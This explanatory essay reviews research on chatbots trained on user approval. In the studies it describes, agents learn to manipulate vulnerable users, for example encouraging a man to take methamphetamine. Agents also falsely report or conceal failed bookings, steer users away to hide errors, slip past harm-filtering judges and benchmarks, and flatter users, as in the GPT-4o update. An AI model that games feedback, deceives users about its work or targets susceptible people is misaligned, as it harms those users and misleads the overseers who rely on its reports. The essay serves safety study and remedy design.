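Many people with a gambling problem would not reward a therapist for encouraging it. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only some users susceptible. Each user came with notes, supposedly from earlier conversations, that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the agent learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

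The researchers trained an agent with users, 10% of whom were susceptible to manipulation. They then showed it two versions of the same man, who was considering taking methamphetamine to get through a week of work, with notes describing him. The agent told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but urged him not to when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

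A simple calculation shows why this pays. Suppose harmful encouragement gets a rating of 9 from susceptible users and 2 from others, while sound advice gets 4 and 8. If q is the probability that a user is susceptible, encouragement earns more on average when:

9q + 2(1 − q) > 4q + 8(1 − q)

This requires q to be above about 55%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the agent needs a clue about 59 times as common among susceptible users as among everyone else. A note that a user is gullible could easily be that strong a clue.

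To see whether the agent needed such obvious notes, the researchers tried other clues, with half of the users susceptible:

- **Clear hints in the user's message.** The agent learned harmful behaviour faster than it had from the notes.
- **Subtle hints in the message.** The agent struggled to tell users apart after one turn but had no trouble with two.
- **Identical opening messages.** The agent had to learn about the user during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.
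- **Favourite colour.** Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The agent learned this faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more cautious.

These tests were easier than the 2% experiment. With the ratings above and half of users susceptible, a clue only 1.2 times as common among susceptible users as among others is enough for encouragement to raise the agent's expected rating. The results therefore show that an agent can use almost any clue, but they don't show that a weak clue would be enough when susceptible users are rare.

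### Safety data, a judge and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting.

The researchers had more success using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale for the judge, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. No version was best in every setting. In therapy and politics, most conversations that passed the judge looked harmless, but the agent could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

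In the booking setting, the judge could see the error, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. This stopped the agent from claiming success, and it instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A user who gives up on the trip never discovers that the booking failed, so this tactic is harder for the user and the judge to notice than a false claim of success.

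Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, harmful agents often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all. Mixing in safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour. The benchmarks failed because they didn't test for this kind of manipulation or include the users who triggered it. The behaviour also sometimes spread beyond the setting where the agent had learned it. For example, an agent trained to give advice on risky choices also lied about bookings.

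### Do simulated users and small models matter?

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that the feedback came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, because booking tools always fail in them or harmful choices reliably lead to good experiences. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their 2% result makes the simulations more relevant, because manipulation could emerge even if only a small minority of real users responded well to it. They also saw harmful behaviour increase in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, although even these are small by current standards.

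*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar but weaker effect in the newer Qwen3-8B and in Llama-3.1-8B. The models, instructed to stay truthful, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and were then trained on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each problem before and after a version of this training that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

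| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, mostly by small amounts. One sales pitch, for example, invented a silicone case that wasn't in the product description. In the one exception, Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. Training without the comments had a similar effect on average, so learning from them gave no clear protection against these increases.

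El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), which shows that what appeals to simulated customers can also appeal to real ones. But people took part only in the evaluation, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. Sharma and colleagues studied real users but didn't train a model on their reactions. Two commercial products provide more direct evidence.

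### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account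 compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the problem that data caused.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to return each day. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The trial also selected for user approval. A company that makes many versions of a model and releases the one users like best can end up with a sycophantic model, even without training on thumbs-up data.

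Once the update reached everyone, some users quickly complained. One jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Users can therefore help correct gaming when it is this obvious. Neither account reports that the model singled out susceptible people, as Williams and colleagues' therapy agent did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases don't establish that training on thumbs-ups caused the crises.

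Restoring the earlier version didn't end the problem, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called that version too sycophantic as well. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, which is evidence that newer models don't have to be more manipulative. But some users found it cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5%.

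### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues ran a clearer test of training on real reactions by comparing three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how heavily users' heart reactions counted in training. Meta AI's users could put a heart on any reply, and did so on about 0.1% of them. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave each version to randomly assigned users for at least a million requests.

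| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The trained versions were more cheerful, but they also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart when they are about to leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered that it had been nice chatting. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

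Here a much larger model than Llama-3-8B learned to game feedback from real users. The behaviour was silly and easy to spot, which makes it very different from encouraging someone's addiction. More worryingly, the reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Safety scores fell in both trained versions. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In those conversations, a heart may reflect how the user feels at the time and is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

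### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy is to ask users for a rating only after they know the outcome. Liang and colleagues trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the product met their needs. During training, a language model simulated the customers and predicted the outcomes. The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who rated them before and after learning the outcome.

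| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

This is the best experimental evidence for any of the remedies. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't change the television the customer receives. Judging the chatbot in hindsight this way requires the actual or simulated outcome, whereas the hindsight policy used in self-distillation is given only the user's reply.

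Later ratings work only if the user eventually recognises the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and often regretted it immediately. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still believed the theories. Later ratings would penalise Claude for drafting the messages but might reward it for endorsing the theories. Ratings can also come too early. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users rated the agent after a harmful choice but before the harm appeared.

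After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Developers would have to measure this carefully, because the sycophantic update did well on one easy measure, whether users come back. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals are also harder for a reward model to predict.

### Limits, constraints and audits

Developers can also train less aggressively for approval. One common method subtracts a penalty, β times the divergence from the starting policy, from the average reward. If flattering answers all earn Δ more reward than other answers, the best policy under this penalty has:

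new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

Suppose Δ is 1 and 1% of answers flatter the user at first. With β = 0.5 the share rises to about 7%, and with β = 0.2 it rises to 60%. A stronger penalty reduces gaming but also reduces what the agent learns from honest approval. In Meta's test, lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 removed the repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the untrained version. Williams and colleagues' method also limits how far the policy can move, but their agent still became harmful.

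A separate limit on harm can be stricter than adding another term to the reward. Suppose a developer scores answers as 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × approval. A helpful answer with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.62, while a charming but less helpful one with 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.69 and wins. If the developer requires helpfulness of at least 0.7, the charming answer fails however much people like it. Han and colleagues propose this kind of constraint to stop the needless goodbyes, but haven't tested it. Its success would depend on the judge. Williams and colleagues used a similar constraint, a filter, and the agent found harmful behaviour that the filter missed. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage answers that could disempower users.

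Audits work best on the kinds of conversations the agent trained on. In therapy and politics, Williams and colleagues' judges could usually recognise harmful replies in such conversations, even though standard benchmarks did not detect the problem. The judges did worse with subtle steering in the other two settings. Random samples also have to be large. If the agent manipulates 2% of users, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no manipulated users. Auditors can instead repeat a conversation with one detail about the user changed, as the researchers did with the man considering methamphetamine. But they have to guess which detail matters, and it may be one that few would think to test, such as the user's favourite colour.

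Newer tests check for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often models use manipulative tactics and how their conversations affect human participants' beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, and include participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. An average over recruited participants could still miss an agent that manipulates only a few unusual users. OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

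Withholding information about users may not stop an agent from targeting susceptible ones. Williams and colleagues' agent found them without any stored notes, and sometimes learned to do so faster than with notes. Giving everyone the same opening message made the agent less accurate, so it missed some susceptible users and gave harmful advice to some who were not susceptible. Removing notes would also make the agent worse at remembering harmless preferences, and would not prevent false bookings, because no user can see the booking system.
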